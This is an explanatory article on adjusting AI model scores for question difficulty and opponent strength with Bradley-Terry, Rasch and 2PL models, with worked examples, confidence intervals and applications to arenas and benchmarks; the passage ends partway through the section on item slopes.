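# Adjusting AI model scores for test difficulty and opponent strength with Bradley-Terry and item response models

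## Why raw scores depend on what a model was tested against

Bradley-Terry models are statistical models that estimate how strong each competitor is from a record of who beat whom, allowing for the strength of the opponents. Item response models estimate each test-taker's ability from a record of right and wrong answers, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. The original subjects were chess players and schoolchildren. Both methods now help to rank AI models, because people test AI in much the same ways, by giving models questions to answer or matching them against other models.

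### Accuracy and win rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a way to mark the answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that an AI model gets right. An arena compares models head to head, without an answer key. In the best-known arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The natural score is the win rate, the share of its contests that a model wins.

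Both scores are averages that don't adjust for the difficulty of the items or the strength of the opponents. Suppose that every item on two benchmarks is either easy or hard. Model A answers 80% of easy items and 20% of hard ones correctly, and model B answers 90% and 36%. If A is tested on 150 easy items and 50 hard ones, it gets 120 + 10 = 130 right out of 200, or 65%. If B is tested on 50 easy items and 150 hard ones, it gets 45 + 54 = 99 right out of 200, or 49.5%. A's accuracy is more than 15 points higher, even though B is better on both easy and hard items.

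Win rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose model C has played only a weak opponent, W, and won 75 of 100 contests, while model D has played only a strong opponent, S, and won 40 of 100. C's win rate is nearly twice D's. But if S has also beaten W in 90 of 100 contests, then D nearly matches an opponent that almost always beats W, while we know only that C usually beats W. We can work out whether C or D would be likely to win a contest between them with a little arithmetic, which is easier in odds than in percentages.

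### Odds, logits and Elo points

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4. S beats W at odds of 90/10 = 9, and D beats S at odds of 40/60 = 2/3. If odds multiply from one opponent to the next, D should beat W at odds of 9 × 2/3 = 6. C beats W at odds of 3, so D should beat C at odds of 6/3 = 2, which means winning about two contests in three.

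The benchmark example has the same structure. On easy items B's odds are 9 and A's are 4; on hard items B's are 9/16 and A's are 1/4. B's odds are 2.25 times A's in both cases, even though B leads by 10 percentage points on easy items and 16 on hard ones. The ratio is exactly constant because the numbers are invented. Real AI models may or may not keep a constant ratio of odds across easy and hard items, and the correction is accurate only to the extent that they do.

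Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. Elo points, used for chess ratings and most arena leaderboards, rescale logits so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds. One logit is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

| Chance of success | Odds | Logit | Lead in Elo points |
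|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 | −382 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 | −241 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 90.9% | 10 | 2.30 | 400 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 798 |

Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 to every rating on a leaderboard would not change any predicted win rate. On the November 22 text leaderboard from Arena (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up, which gives it an expected win rate of 51% against that model. It was 34 points ahead of the fifteenth-place model, which it should beat about 55% of the time.

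The logistic function converts a logit x back to a probability: σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Its graph is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A gain of one logit raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 73%, from 90% to 96%, or from 99% to 99.6%. The same improvement adds 23 points on a well-matched test and about half a point on a test the model has nearly mastered.

### Ability minus opposition

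Both corrections rest on the same idea, which is to write the logit of success as a subtraction. Ability, written θ, is the number that the statistical model assigns to an AI model's strength. In an arena the opposition is another model's ability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ₁ − θ₂

On a benchmark the opposition is the difficulty of the item, written b, on the same scale:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

The upper equation is the Bradley-Terry model. The lower one is the Rasch model, the simplest item response model. An AI model's expected score on an item is 50% when its ability equals the item's difficulty and guessing plays no part. The item acts like an opponent that wins whenever the AI model answers incorrectly.

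*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen separate arguments that lead to the subtraction. One of them, which it traces to I. J. Good in 1955, starts from the assumption made above for W, S and D, that the odds of i beating j times the odds of j beating k equal the odds of i beating k. If this holds for every three competitors, the Bradley-Terry equation follows, with a single number for each competitor.

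Nobody knows the models' abilities or the items' difficulties beforehand. An item's failure rate is an unreliable measure of its difficulty because it depends on which models attempted the item, and an item that only strong models have attempted will look easy. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are as well as on how many fail. The fit therefore has to estimate abilities and difficulties together from all the results.

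The usual method is maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a set of values is the probability that the observed results would have if those values were true, and the method picks the set with the highest likelihood. Suppose a model won seven particular contests out of ten against one opponent. That record would have a probability of about 0.0010 if the model's true chance of winning were 50%, 0.0022 if it were 70%, and 0.0005 if it were 90%. The probability is highest at 70%, so 70% is the maximum likelihood estimate. A Bradley-Terry or item response fit estimates every ability and difficulty together in the same way, using the full table of results.

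### From chess and school tests to AI

This problem arose in chess before it arose in AI. Ernst Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, published in German in 1929, opens with the usual tournament, in which every player meets every other equally often and players are ranked by games won. Counting wins is fair there because everyone has faced the same field. Zermelo, a German mathematician better known for set theory, wanted a method for tournaments where some pairs play more often than others. His solution was to find the values of what he called playing strengths that made the observed results most likely.

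Glickman, who like some others dates Zermelo's paper to 1928, calls it "far ahead of its time" in *Introductory note to 1928* and says the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, while working on comparing experimental treatments in pairs. As *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* points out, they also recommended judging differences on the logarithms of the strengths. Those logarithms are the abilities above. Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the United States Chess Federation's rating committee from 1959 to 1976, developed the closely related chess ratings that carry his name and described them in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978).

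Item response models developed separately from the Bradley-Terry model, in testing. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model for test answers in 1960. In 1968 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum described the two-parameter, or 2PL, model, which gives each item its own slope, meaning how fast the expected score rises as ability passes difficulty. The practical use of these models was "enabling comparisons between students even when they took different exams", according to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Hamilton and colleagues cite David Andrich's 1978 work as the earliest to connect the Rasch and Bradley-Terry models explicitly.

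Chatbot Arena brought chess rating methods to language models in May 2023. It began with Elo, which updates ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That December, LMSYS, the group behind the site, announced a switch to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, which gave steadier ratings. Its post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explains that Elo's running updates suit chess players better than AI models because players improve or decline while most models stay the same, and because the site has the complete record of votes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the standard model as the baseline for ranking language models. In benchmarking, item response models have become more widely used, both for single items and, as in the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, for whole benchmarks.

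### Why AI makes the problem worse

AI models improve so fast that their tests soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which the strongest models all score about the same. Very hard tests can't distinguish between weaker models. For example, GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

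In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 language benchmarks with the statistical noise in that gap. They found high or very high saturation in 29. The count is uncertain because their formula treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had only 100, which inflates the noise. When they used the full test sizes instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions.

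The usual response to a saturated test is to replace it with a new one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes several such replacements: MMLU-Pro brought harder questions after scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU had bunched together, LiveBench uses recent questions, and Humanity's Last Exam collects deliberately difficult ones from experts. Each replacement breaks the series of scores, because a model's 60% on the new test isn't comparable to its predecessor's 90% on the old one.

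Models of the same generation also take different tests. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 evaluation reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled a table of 84 models by 133 benchmarks and could fill 23.3% of its cells, with about four in five scores coming from the developers' own materials. Even when two tests share a name, the software for running and marking them sometimes differs, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

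Simple averages can rank models very badly when a table has that many missing results. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated test-takers whose true order was known, then removed results in a biased way and varied the spread of difficulty. With complete data, ranking by simple average matched the true order. In the worst case, the average's rank correlation with the true order fell to 0.242, while an item response fit never dropped below 0.993. These simulations are a good reason to be wary of averages, but they don't show that an item response fit would do as well on real AI models, which may not follow its equation.

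In arenas, a model's opponents change over time. Arena's text leaderboard of November 2026 covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Those models form about 91,000 possible pairs, but a large share of the pairs can never meet because the site retires old models from its contests as new ones come in. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records thirteen additions to the text leaderboard in September alone. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), new and leading models may also appear more often than others, though the site reweights the votes in its fit to compensate. An unchanged model's raw win rate will fall as the field improves. If it wins 60% of the time against a typical opponent today, it will win about 46% once the typical opponent is 100 Elo points stronger.

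It is sometimes hard to tell how much of the difference between two models' scores came from the opponents they faced. In 2023 LMSYS rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1,201 and the June version at 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older model against the newer one. LMSYS had retired the March version that summer, so it had never faced the models added later. LMSYS listed this as one possible explanation for the gap, along with a change in the users and a real preference for the older version. It then put the March version back online, and after about 1,000 new votes the model was still doing well, which is some evidence that the missing opponents didn't cause the gap.

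*EvalSafetyGap* argues that MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam serve different goals and do not fit on a single difficulty scale that holds over time. But Ho and colleagues put 38 benchmarks on one scale, and the resulting ranking of models broadly matches users' experience. Under what conditions does adjusting for test difficulty and opponent strength make AI scores comparable across benchmarks and arena pairings, when the models, questions and pairings all keep changing?

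## How the Bradley-Terry model corrects for opponent strength

Written with the logistic function σ, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that model i beats model j as:

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

A leaderboard can use maximum likelihood to estimate the models' abilities from their results. The estimated abilities make each model's expected number of wins, given the opponents it faced, equal to its actual number of wins.

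### Matching actual wins to expected wins

Suppose that i and j have met nᵢⱼ times, with no ties, and that i won wᵢⱼ of those games. If the games are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the results. Its logarithm is a sum in which each game appears once, under its winner:

ln L = Σ wᵢⱼ ln σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

At the best-fitting abilities, a small change to any one of them no longer raises the likelihood. The slope of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). So if p is i's chance of winning a particular game, raising θᵢ increases the log-likelihood at a rate of 1 − p if i won that game, and decreases it at a rate of p if i lost. A win that was almost certain therefore pushes θᵢ up very little, and an unlikely win pushes it up a lot. At the maximum, the upward and downward pushes on each model cancel out:

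(sum of 1 − p over i's wins) − (sum of p over i's losses) = 0

Moving all the p terms to the other side gives the estimating equation:

i's total wins = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The left side is the number of games i won. The right side is the number of wins expected for a model of i's ability against the opponents i faced. There is one equation for each model, and the fit solves them together. *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (2020) uses the same condition to rate hockey teams.

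This equation removes the advantage of playing weak opponents. Suppose a model wins 75 of 100 games. If its opponent is rated 1,000 Elo points, the rating that predicts 75 wins is 1,191. If its opponent is rated 1,200, that rating is 1,391. Wins are easier to get against the weaker opponent, but the same number of wins implies a rating 200 points lower.

Once the schedule is fixed, the Bradley-Terry fit uses only each model's total number of wins, a property that Hamilton and colleagues trace to work by Bühlmann and Huber in 1963. A model with a hard schedule gets credit because it is expected to win fewer games, and that credit is the same whether its wins come against strong or weak opponents. If i beats j, j beats k and k beats i, reversing all three results changes no totals and therefore no abilities, so the fit can't represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern.

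If every model has the same schedule, opponent strength needs no correction, and ranking by ability gives the same order as ranking by wins. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) gives an invented example with five AI agents in which each pair meets 20 to 24 times. The fitted ratings put the agents in the same order as their raw scores.

### A worked example with four models

Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 games, B beats C in 75 of 100, and D beats C in 80 of 100, and no other pairs play each other. D has the highest win rate, but it has only played C, which loses most of its games.

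The estimating equation for A is 75 = 100 σ(θA − θB), so A's odds against B are 3 and the gap is ln 3, or 1.10 logits. The equation for D is 80 = 100 σ(θD − θC), which gives odds of 4 and a gap of 1.39 logits. B's equation sets its 100 wins equal to its expected wins against A and C. It has 25 expected wins against A, so it must have 75 against C, which gives odds of 3. C's equation then holds automatically, because its expected wins, 25 against B and 20 against D, add up to the 45 games it won.

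The odds multiply along the chain, so A's odds against C are 3 × 3 = 9. D's odds against C are 4, so A's odds against D are 9/4.

| Model | Opponents | Wins and losses | Win rate | Odds against C | Elo points, with C set at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 75–25 | 75% | 9 | 1,382 |
| D | C | 80–20 | 80% | 4 | 1,241 |
| B | A, C | 100–100 | 50% | 3 | 1,191 |
| C | B, D | 45–155 | 22.5% | 1 | 1,000 |

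The fit puts A 141 Elo points above D and predicts that A would win 69% (9/13) of their games, even though D has the better record.

Hamilton and colleagues recount Jech's 1983 argument for multiplying the odds. Suppose one A–B game and one B–C game are picked at random. If A won the first and B won the second, that counts as a win for A over C. If B won the first and C won the second, it counts as a win for C over A. Any other combination counts for neither. In this example, A gets a win with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and C gets one with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, a ratio of 9 to 1. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The argument assumes that results against B measure A and C equally well.

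### Solving the equations by repeated guessing

The four-model example is easy because its results form a single chain. In a real arena, most models have many opponents in common, and the equations have no formula for a solution. Zermelo's method starts from a guess and improves it. It uses strengths, π = e^θ, so that i's odds against j are πᵢ/πⱼ. In these terms the estimating equation becomes:

πᵢ = (i's total wins) / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

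Every model starts with a strength of 1. Each round calculates the right side of the equation for every model and uses the answers as the new strengths, until the numbers stop changing. In the first round all opponents have the same strength, so each model's new strength is just twice its win rate, and D leads A. The second round uses the new, low strength of D's only opponent, and A moves ahead. The table gives the strengths in the example after each round, divided by C's.

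| Round | A | B | C | D | A's odds against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 1 | 3.56 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 4.91 | 2.40 | 1 | 4.29 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 6.95 | 2.61 | 1 | 4.58 | 1.52 |
| Final | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.25 |

Zermelo's method is slow, and after five rounds A's odds are still well short of 2.25. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation so that a model's wins count in proportion to the chance that it would have lost:

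πᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

Newman proved that this version reaches the same answer and found it over a hundred times faster on some data. It works best if each model's new strength is used immediately to calculate the next model's. When both methods do this, five rounds on the four-model example give odds of 2.26 with Newman's version and 2.04 with Zermelo's. Fang and colleagues warn that updating all the strengths at once can prevent Newman's version from converging when the competitors fall into two groups and nearly every contest is between the groups.

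Neither method can give a finite rating to a model that has won every game. At any finite ability, its expected wins are fewer than its actual wins, so its estimate goes to infinity. Many arenas keep such estimates finite by adding a small penalty for extreme abilities.

### How certain is a corrected ranking?

The 141-point gap between A and D rests on 300 games, none of them between A and D. To find its margin of error, start with a single pair. If i beats j with probability p, the win rate over n games has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Converting the win rate to logits stretches small differences by a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), which has to be squared for a variance. The variance of the estimated gap is therefore

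1 / (n p(1 − p))

and the standard error is its square root. In a chain the gaps add up, and so do their variances:

| Link | Win rate | Variance of the gap, in logits squared |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 1 / (100 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.0533 |
| B over C | 75% | 0.0533 |
| D over C | 80% | 1 / (100 × 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.0625 |
| A over D | – | 0.1692 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.1692, which is 0.411 logits, or about 71 Elo points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 1 to 281 points. The reversal is therefore only just statistically significant. If A had lost one more game to B, for a record of 74–26, the gap would have been 132 points and the interval would have included zero.

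D's lead in raw win rate was even less certain. The difference between 80% and 75% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. The raw comparison was weak evidence for D, and it was misleading because it ignored opponent strength. The corrected comparison is fairer but still imprecise.

The best way to estimate the gap between A and D more precisely would be to have them play each other. Adding 100 games between them would cut the standard error from 71 points to about 33. Playing 900 more games among the three original pairs, bringing each pair to 400, would cut it only to about 36. Each link in a chain adds its own error, so the estimated gap between two models connected only through several others is imprecise even when every model has played many games.

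All these figures assume that each vote is independent. Kovuru and Jannu point out that one judge often casts many votes and brings the same tastes to all of them. They recommend treating each judge's votes as a group when calculating the error, and publishing no interval if there are too few judges. In their example, 211 votes would support intervals if 211 people had cast them, but not if three people had.

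The company behind Chatbot Arena, formerly called LMArena, now shows this uncertainty in its leaderboard ranks. Each model gets a rank based on its score, plus a rank spread from the best to the worst position it could hold given every model's confidence interval.

### Why lopsided games carry little information

The quantity p(1 − p) is the information in one game, and it is largest when the two models are equally strong.

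| Win rate | Information per game | Standard error after 100 games, in Elo points | Games needed to match 100 even games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 35 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 40 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 58 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 175 | 2,525 |

Strong models nearly always beat very weak ones, so those games show little about how strong the winner is. Suppose a model improves by 50 Elo points. Against an equal opponent, its expected number of wins in 100 games rises from 50 to 57, while chance typically moves the total by about 5. Against an opponent it already beats 90% of the time, the improvement adds only two wins, and chance moves the total by 3. Against one it already beats 99% of the time, the improvement adds a quarter of a win.

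This matters for benchmarks that save money by comparing every model with a single reference model. With 22 models there are 231 possible pairs, but only 21 include a given reference. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of reference matters. Five AI judges each compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests and creative writing tasks, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the pairs, then checked how well they could reproduce the full ranking using each model as the only reference.

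The strongest and weakest models were the worst references. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B as the reference put only 5 of the 231 model pairs in the wrong order. Using OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, put 21 pairs in the wrong order, and using Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom, put 20 in the wrong order. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared.

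When every model faces the same single opponent, the Bradley-Terry model has no differences in opponent strength to correct for, so it ranks the models by raw win rate. The choice of that opponent, called the reference, still affects how much of the data is useful, and the correction can't fix this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts it would take to detect that one model is better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. It would take 1,372 prompts with o3 as the reference and 1,012 with the most informative reference, but the benchmark has only 750.

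A good reference also doesn't guarantee a ranking that people would agree with. Against Chatbot Arena's human ranking, o3 was again the worst reference, and even the best reference produced a ranking that agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the best match with the all-pairs ranking). Much of that disagreement comes from the AI judge, whose preferences differ from those of human voters. Which models are mid-ranking also depends on the set being ranked, so a reference that works well today will become too weak as models improve.

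### Ties

Arena voters can usually declare a tie. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, so a model's total in the estimating equation becomes its wins plus half its ties. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an arena where researchers judge answers about scientific literature, did the same by copying every vote and splitting the tied copies equally between the two models.

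Counting ties as half-wins narrows the gaps between ratings. Suppose one model wins 44 games against another, loses 22 and ties 34. With ties as half-wins, its score is 61%, which implies a lead of 78 Elo points. Without the ties, it won two games for every loss, which implies a lead of 120 points. Both leads are valid, but the first predicts the model's average score, while the second predicts how often it wins games that aren't tied. Two arenas that handle ties differently will therefore report different gaps for the same models.

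The half-win rule treats a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, but *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this is mostly wrong. The paper studied three sets of arena votes, in which 30–40% of contests were ties. Closely rated models did not tie noticeably more often than others, and ties were slightly rarer only in the most mismatched tenth of contests. Ties depended more on the prompt. They were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts than on others, and 35% more likely on the most objective prompts, such as questions with a single right answer. GPT-4.1 rated the prompts' difficulty and objectivity, so these figures depend on the accuracy of its ratings.

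Tang and colleagues then went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far. Predictions improved slightly when ties left the ratings unchanged. For a version of Bradley-Terry that updates ratings after each vote, accuracy on one dataset rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Dropping the same number of votes at random didn't help, so the improvement came from ignoring ties in particular.

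If easy prompts cause ties, then counting ties as half-wins makes the same two models look closer together in an arena with easier prompts. Other versions of the Bradley-Terry model, from Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970, estimate the frequency of ties from the data. They still assume that ties are most common between equally strong models, so they don't solve this problem. SciArena, which has harder prompts and expert voters, had far fewer ties. About 11% of its 20,832 votes were ties or judgments that both answers were bad.

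### Updating after each game or fitting all games at once

Elo's original method doesn't solve the estimating equations. It changes two ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

After each game, Elo changes a model's rating by K × (result − expected result). The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from the ratings before the game. If a model's probability of winning was p, it gains K(1 − p) points for a win and drops K × p points for a loss. The same differences between actual and expected results appeared in the derivation of the estimating equation, so each Elo update is a small step towards a higher likelihood. A batch fit uses all the games together and adjusts the ratings until these differences sum to zero for each model.

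Elo and a batch fit can disagree because Elo depends on the order of the games. Suppose two models both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each wins five of ten games against the other. A batch fit rates them as equal. But if one model wins the first five games and the other wins the last five, Elo puts the later winner about 50 points ahead, even if neither model has changed.

LMSYS ran into this problem soon after it launched Chatbot Arena. A large value of Elo's K made the ratings jump around, and a small one made new models slow to reach their proper ratings. As a compromise, LMSYS shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders, ran Elo on each, and combined the results. This gave stable ratings, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included variation from the order of the votes. When LMSYS switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, the average ratings hardly changed, but the intervals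 became more accurate, and newly added models with few votes had visibly wider ones. Zhao and colleagues also chose a batch fit for SciArena because Elo is sensitive to the order of comparisons.

A batch fit also lets an arena remove bad votes. If the arena discovers that some votes came from a bot, it can delete them and refit the model. With sequential updates, those votes have already affected every later rating.

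A batch fit, however, assumes that each model's ability stays the same. When LMSYS switched to batch fitting, it stopped pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4 so that this assumption would hold better. But companies can change the models behind their services without notice. A batch fit then gives the model a single rating that averages its old and new performance, while a sequential rating gradually moves towards the new level. Sequential ratings never converge, which LMArena described as both their benefit and their drawback. CoArena's design uses both methods. Each vote immediately moves a sequential rating, so that the voter can see its effect, and a batch fit every 30 seconds produces the official leaderboard.

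## How item response models correct for question difficulty

Written with the logistic function, the Rasch model gives the chance that AI model i answers item j correctly as:

P(i solves j) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

*Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from the Stanford AIMS Lab, treats the Rasch and Bradley-Terry models as the same model, except that the second number is a question's difficulty in Rasch and an opponent's strength in Bradley-Terry. A benchmark is then a tournament in which AI models play only against questions. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the wins and losses of both the AI models and the questions gives the Rasch abilities and difficulties.

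### Matching correct answers to expected correct answers

The estimating equation carries over from the arena. The upward pushes from correct answers and the downward pushes from wrong ones must again cancel out, which means that:

i's correct answers = Σⱼ σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

The sum covers only the items that i attempted. A model that took harder items has a lower expected score, so it needs fewer correct answers to reach the same ability. Every item has a matching equation, with a sum over the models that attempted it:

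number of models that solved j = Σᵢ σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

The fit solves all these equations together. As with arena ratings, only differences matter, so the analyst must fix a zero point, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero. A model that gets every item right has no finite ability estimate, like an undefeated competitor in an arena. An item that every model solves, or that none does, has no finite difficulty estimate.

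### A worked example with known difficulties

Suppose one set of items has a known difficulty of −1 and another has a known difficulty of +1. Model X takes only the easier set and gets 80% right, while Model Y takes only the harder set and gets 60% right.

A score of 80% means odds of 4, so X's ability is ln 4 = 1.39 logits above the difficulty of its items, at −1 + 1.39 = 0.39. A score of 60% means odds of 1.5, which puts Y's ability at 1 + 0.41 = 1.41. Y's ability is about 1.0 logit higher, or 177 Elo points, although its raw score is 20 percentage points lower. The Rasch model also predicts how each would do on the other's items:

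| Model | Score on items of difficulty −1 | Score on items of difficulty +1 | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% (observed) | 35% (predicted) | 0.39 |
| Y | 92% (predicted) | 60% (observed) | 1.41 |

The formula for the margin of error is the same as in an arena. If each model answered 100 items, the variance of the gap is 1/(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 1/(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.104, and the standard error is 0.32 logits. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.7 logits, so Y's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

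That interval assumes that the difficulties are exactly right, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. X's higher raw score gives it a 0.98-logit advantage, but Y's items are two logits harder, so Y comes out ahead. If Y's items were only one logit harder, X and Y would be almost equal. Because X and Y share no items, estimating the difference in difficulty requires information from other models or items.

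### When the correction changes nothing

If two models take the same items, the Rasch model always ranks them by accuracy. It estimates each model's ability as the level at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. On the same items, the expected number rises with ability in the same way for both models, so the one with more correct answers gets the higher estimate. Likewise, Bradley-Terry ranks models by win rate in arenas where every model has the same schedule.

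As with wins in an arena, it doesn't matter which items a model solved, only how many. Let u be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let S be the model's total number of correct answers. The log-likelihood of its answers is:

ln L = θS − Σⱼ uⱼbⱼ − Σⱼ ln(1 + e^(θ − bⱼ))

The middle term depends on which items the model solved, but it doesn't contain θ, so it can't affect the ability estimate. A model that solves only the five hardest items out of ten gets the same estimate as one that solves only the five easiest. Solving only the five hardest would be very surprising under the Rasch model, and should make an evaluator suspect an error in the items or a poor fit. Stanford AIMS Lab proves that if the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, the logistic curve is the only smooth curve that makes the total number of correct answers sufficient for estimating ability.

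In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets. On one dataset, Civil Comments, the models' estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.99 with their average scores and gave identical rankings. The identical rankings follow from the Rasch equation, so they aren't evidence that it describes AI well. Predicting answers that the researchers left out of the fit is a better test. Given one correct and one wrong answer from the left-out data, the fitted Rasch model assigned the higher chance of success to the correct one about 83% of the time.

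The correction matters most in adaptive testing, where a program chooses each model's next item based on how well the model has done so far. The program looks for items that the model has about a 50% chance of solving, because these are the most informative, as even contests are in an arena. Weak and strong models will then both score about 50%, so accuracy is almost useless for telling which is better. Their estimated abilities still differ, because the strong model scored 50% on harder items. Truong and colleagues tested adaptive selection on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that they had left out when estimating the difficulties. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection gave ability estimates much closer to the one from the full dataset than random selection did.

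### Why an item's failure rate is not its difficulty

Suppose models with an ability of 0 attempt one item and half of them fail, so its difficulty is 0. Models with an ability of 2 attempt another item and only 30% fail. The second item has the lower failure rate, but its difficulty is 2 − ln(0.7/0.3) = 1.15, so models with an ability of 0 would fail it about 76% of the time.

This can easily happen on benchmarks that add new questions. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a table of results for 72 models and 1,055 problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The table is 88.8% full because older models took earlier versions of the problem set. Newer models tend to be more capable, so the problems that only they attempted will look easier than they are. Filling in the missing results as failures would make those problems look harder than they are.

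If every model attempts every item, the Rasch model ranks items by failure rate, for the same reason that it ranks models by accuracy. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* ran 12 models on the items of its non-agentic benchmarks and estimated their difficulty with a Rasch fit instead of failure rates. Because every model attempted every item, the fit changes the spacing between items but not their order. An item that only the six weakest models fail gets the same difficulty as one that only the six strongest fail. The Rasch model accounts for the capability of the models that attempted an item, but only a more flexible model also accounts for the capability of those that failed it.

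### Giving each item its own slope

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally well, so the ratio of two models' odds of success is the same on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that evaluators can check this directly with AI by asking a model the same question many times and measuring its chance of success, which would not work with a student, who would remember the question.

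The 2PL model lets the ratio vary by giving each item a slope, a:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

Suppose two items have the same difficulty, but one has a slope of 2 and the other 0.5. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty solves the steep item 88% of the time and the shallow one 62% of the time. A model one unit below solves them 12% and 38% of the time, so the steep item separates the two models much better.

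Raising a model's ability slightly raises its logit on item j by aⱼ times as much. Each item's push on the estimate is therefore multiplied by its slope, and the estimating equation becomes:

Σⱼ aⱼ(uᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ) = 0

An item's residual is the actual result minus the expected one, uᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ. The residuals add up to zero in the Rasch model, and in the 2PL model they do once each is multiplied by its item's slope. Under the 2PL model, an AI model's estimated ability therefore depends on the sum of the slopes of the items it answered correctly, so two AI models with the same accuracy can have different estimated abilities.

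For example, take a test of 100 items, all with a difficulty of 0. Half have a slope of 2 and half have a slope of 0.5. Models M and N each get 65 right:

| Model | Steep items solved | Shallow items solved | Accuracy | Weighted total | 2PL ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 65% | 2 × 40 + 0.5 × 25 = 92.5 | 0.63 |
| N | 30 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 65% | 2 × 30 + 0.5 × 35 = 77.5 | 0.29 |

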